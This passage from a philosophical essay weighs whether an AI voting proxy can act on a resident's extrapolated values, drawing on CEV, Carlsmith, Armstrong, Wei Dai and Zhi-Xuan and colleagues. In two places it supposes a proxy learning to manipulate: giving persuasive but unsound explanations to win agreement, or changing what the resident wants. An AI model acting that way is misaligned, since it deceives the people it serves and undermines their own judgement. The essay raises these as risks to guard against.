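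The person's own attitudes are a more natural basis. The resident could say how they want their values extrapolated, as CEV's phrase "more the people we wished we were" suggests. But they might disagree with themselves about this too, trusting their cool judgement in the morning and their feelings in the evening. People can also be wrong about it. Someone might sincerely endorse a method that locks in their present beliefs before they learn anything, and most people would want to tell them that they wouldn't choose it if they thought more.

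This leads to the third basis, the method the person would choose if they were idealised, which is circular unless someone has already said how to idealise them. Requiring the person to approve of the method after going through it doesn't help much, because a resident brainwashed into loving data centres would probably approve of the brainwashing. Adding more checks doesn't settle the question either, however many are added. If ten copies of the resident thought for a thousand years, a hundred copies thinking for a million years might catch mistakes that the ten had missed.

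Carlsmith allows that the methods may still agree on a good deal. Hardly any version of him that he would take seriously wants to spend its life eating bricks or torturing cats, and this is enough to show that those would be mistakes for him. Beyond such cases, he thinks people have to treat their possible selves as advisers and decide which of them to trust. He describes a friend who worried that his idealised self might turn out like the Harry Potter villain Voldemort. The friend seemed to assume that he would then have to accept Voldemort's values, but Carlsmith writes that "your counterfactual self does not bind you", so the friend could refuse them.

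Many people hope that all reasonable methods of extrapolating a person's values will agree in the end, but relying on this is risky for someone who already has a firm conviction. If the methods disagree, a resident who has cared about the river all their life might give up that conviction for the output of a method no better than its rivals. Someone with no settled view may lose nothing by deferring, because they get the right answer if the methods agree, and no answer was right if they don't.

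### People who agree now may not agree later

CEV also depends on different people's extrapolated values agreeing. In a later essay, Carlsmith discusses the hope that most people would reach similar values on reflection, and calls it a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

His doubt starts with an argument about AI. Two goals can lead to the same actions in familiar situations but to very different ones when somebody pursues them to the limit. Suppose two neighbours give jobs and the river equal weight, but only the second minds noise.

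| Proposal | Jobs | River | Noise | First neighbour's total | Second neighbour's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Warehouse | 3 | −1 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| Quarry | 1 | −3 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| Valley rebuilt to suit the first neighbour | 60 | 40 | 150 | +100 | −50 |

They vote the same way on the warehouse and the quarry, and might believe all their lives that they have the same values. A powerful AI that served only the first neighbour would make the valley unbearable for the second.

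Carlsmith's own example is two schools of utilitarians, who both judge actions by their effects on well-being. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two schools have much in common, but given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would empty it of beings that could suffer.

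Stuart Armstrong argues in *CEV* that coherence and extrapolation conflict in Yudkowsky's proposal, because the further an AI extrapolates people's values, the less agreement it will find. A Marxist, a libertarian and a fundamentalist Christian may all be equally polite to their neighbours. Their ideologies matter more when they vote or give to charity, and most when they imagine a perfect world, which the others may find hellish. Armstrong would first work out what people want in common and extrapolate only that.

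Someone who appears to be Yudkowsky replies that the AI would look at how people respond to particular situations they might live through, which leaves little room for their grand theories. It would model what a fundamentalist would choose if they expected the same events as the AI does, rather than tell them that God doesn't exist and record the angry response. He admits that he hadn't formulated the issue when he wrote the proposal, and is still unsure how to balance people's verbal judgements against their urges. Someone else objects that people in everyday life may behave alike only because society makes them, in which case the agreement Armstrong wants to start from is also shallower than it looks. Others expect people to compromise as they learn more, since cooperation has grown over history.

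A ballot falls in the middle of Armstrong's range. Voting requires more than good manners but much less than a design for the universe, so a voting proxy should meet less divergence than CEV would. The proxy loses that advantage if it starts from the resident's ideal town and works backwards to the data centre.

### Values in unfamiliar situations

Wei Dai, a computer engineer with several posts in the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* collection, doubts that people's values are a safe starting point. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike their training data, and anyone who searches for inputs that fool them can usually find some. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to be different. They formed in a narrow range of situations, and outside that range people's judgements may be close to random.

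In one of Dai's examples, a person finds that a computer game has accidentally evolved creatures that seem to be conscious. It isn't obvious whether the person may switch the game off, or whether saving it first would matter if they never planned to run it again. Their gut feelings come from a world without such creatures, so there is little reason to trust those feelings here. Leaving the game running could also be wrong, because it could use resources that would do more good elsewhere.

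If people judge right and wrong by their values, it is hard to see how those values could themselves be wrong. Dai answers that some values still seem more arbitrary than others. A preference caused by a stray cosmic ray hitting someone's brain would have a weaker claim than one they had reasons for, and a random reaction to a very unfamiliar situation is similar to the preference caused by the cosmic ray. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss a related argument, that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that should make people trust them less.

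The other objection is that Dai trusts reflection too much. Elaborate reasoning has persuaded people that they must kill a whole class of others to bring about a golden age, when their instincts would have told them it was wrong. Dai came to think that instinct and reasoning should check each other, though both can fail in the same direction.

One of Dai's warnings applies directly to proxies, even though an ordinary ballot measure is far less strange than the game. A system that searches for what people like most, or for arguments they accept, is in effect also searching for ways to exploit their weaknesses. If a developer rewards a proxy whenever the resident agrees with its explanation, the proxy could learn to give persuasive explanations whether or not they are sound. Preventing this is harder than causing it, because agreement is easy to measure and nobody has a good test for whether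 an argument informed the resident or manipulated them.

### Extrapolating in part

These objections suggest that a proxy should act on only part of an extrapolation, not that it should ignore what the resident would think if they knew more. There are several ways to choose which part to act on.

A proxy could be restricted to acting only where different extrapolations agree. This works best for ruling things out, as with the bricks and the cats. The resident's possible selves are more likely to disagree about a ballot measure, since measures that nearly everyone would oppose rarely reach the ballot. When they disagree, the proxy would leave the vote to the resident. The proxy could also prefer results that leave later choices open, as a temporary ban does, although the resident may have good reasons to want the matter settled.

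Moving in small steps that the resident endorses one by one keeps the actual person involved. But a series of acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable result. Suppose the resident's support for data centres is 45 out of 100, and they will accept any argument that moves it by no more than 3 points. After 25 steps of 2 points each, their support is 95, though they might have refused that change outright at the start.

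A commenter on Armstrong's post suggests a helpful test, using the example of heroin addiction, where the desire seems to protect itself. One can ask whether an earlier version of the person would have wanted to be rid of the desire, and whether the person would be glad once it was gone. A brainwashed resident passes the second half of this test but probably fails the first. Applied to the 25 steps, the test would require the resident to approve of the whole route at both 45 and 95. It would sometimes block real moral progress, because people are sometimes grateful for changes they would not have welcomed beforehand.

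Carlsmith's later essay suggests that people may not need to agree on their ideals. Human societies have always relied partly on checks and balances rather than on everyone having the same values, so nobody had to find out what their neighbours would do with unlimited power. A proxy with one vote fits easily into that arrangement, because the other voters limit the damage if it extrapolates badly.

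### Whether anyone else can deliberate for a person

Even an accurate extrapolation may leave something out. Over a weekend of hearings, the resident might meet a farmer who depends on the river, become able to explain their own vote, and take a new interest in how the town uses water. If a proxy instead predicts that the resident would have chosen no, and votes that way, the town receives the same vote, but the resident still wants to vote yes for the same reasons as before. Strictly speaking, the proxy hasn't delivered the resident's considered judgement, because the resident never made one.

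This matters more if Carlsmith is right that people partly create their values by choosing. Someone else can discover an existing fact about the resident, such as their blood type. But if the resident's view of the river doesn't exist until they have thought about it, the proxy can't discover that view and would be helping to create it.

But people already delegate most of their judgements. They take medicines on a doctor's word and vote for parties whose programmes they haven't read. Many ask a friend who follows the school board how to vote in its elections. Nobody has time to deliberate about everything, and someone who tried would think less carefully about the things that matter most to them. Choosing whom to trust also takes judgement. Without a proxy, the resident would probably vote on most ballot measures in a hurry or not at all, which would do little to develop their values either.

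This reply seems convincing for any single measure, but it is weaker for somebody who delegates everything that might have changed them. A patient who follows a doctor's advice already wants to be healthy and mostly needs help achieving that, while the vote on the river is partly about what the resident wants for the town. People also usually stay involved in some decisions, which teaches them what to expect of the people they trust. A resident could do the same by deliberating about a few measures each year and leaving the rest to the proxy, though how many would be enough is an open question.

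An AI can also help people reflect without deciding for them, as the chatbot that guided people's reflection did. In an interview with Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill suggests training AIs to help users reflect on their values and consider the consequences for other people, without promoting a particular moral view. This takes the resident more time than using a proxy, but the resident comes away with their own reasons.

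### Norms for the role instead of a perfect match

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues against making anyone's preferences, present or idealised, the target for an AI to match. It argues that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and sometimes have no complete ranking to match. Even with full information, the resident may be unable to say how many jobs would make up for a low river. A formula that gives the river a weight of 1.2 or 1.5 assumes that such a number exists.

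Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that aiming at informed preferences solves part of the problem. If someone changes their mind because they learned something, their later view has a better claim to be followed than their earlier one. But people's values also change when they take up an art in order to appreciate it, adopt a new way of life, or get used to conditions they once found intolerable. In these cases the later preferences aren't better informed, so information can't decide between them and the earlier ones. An AI that serves whatever the person wants now could be rewarded for changing what they want. Giving weight to the preferences from each period of a person's life requires somebody to choose the weights.

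They propose instead to hold an AI to standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and to have everyone with a stake negotiate them. They still allow simple preference matching for narrow tasks like buying groceries, where people are willing to trade price against quality. Preference matching suits a vote on the river less well, because the vote can involve values that the resident doesn't want to trade against each other.

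The standards for a voting proxy might resemble a lawyer's duties to a client. The proxy would follow an explicit instruction after giving any warning it thought necessary, tell the resident when it was guessing, and never try to change the resident's values to make its own job easier. These duties would hold whether or not the resident had a single true extrapolated self.

Such rules don't determine how a proxy should vote, so it still needs some account of what the resident wants. People will also disagree about the rules, such as whether a proxy may ever vote against a stated preference. But a town could settle such a disagreement once, in public, and anyone could then check whether the proxies complied. Ruth and Lena want opposite things for the river, but both could accept a rule that a proxy must ask before voting based on a guess.
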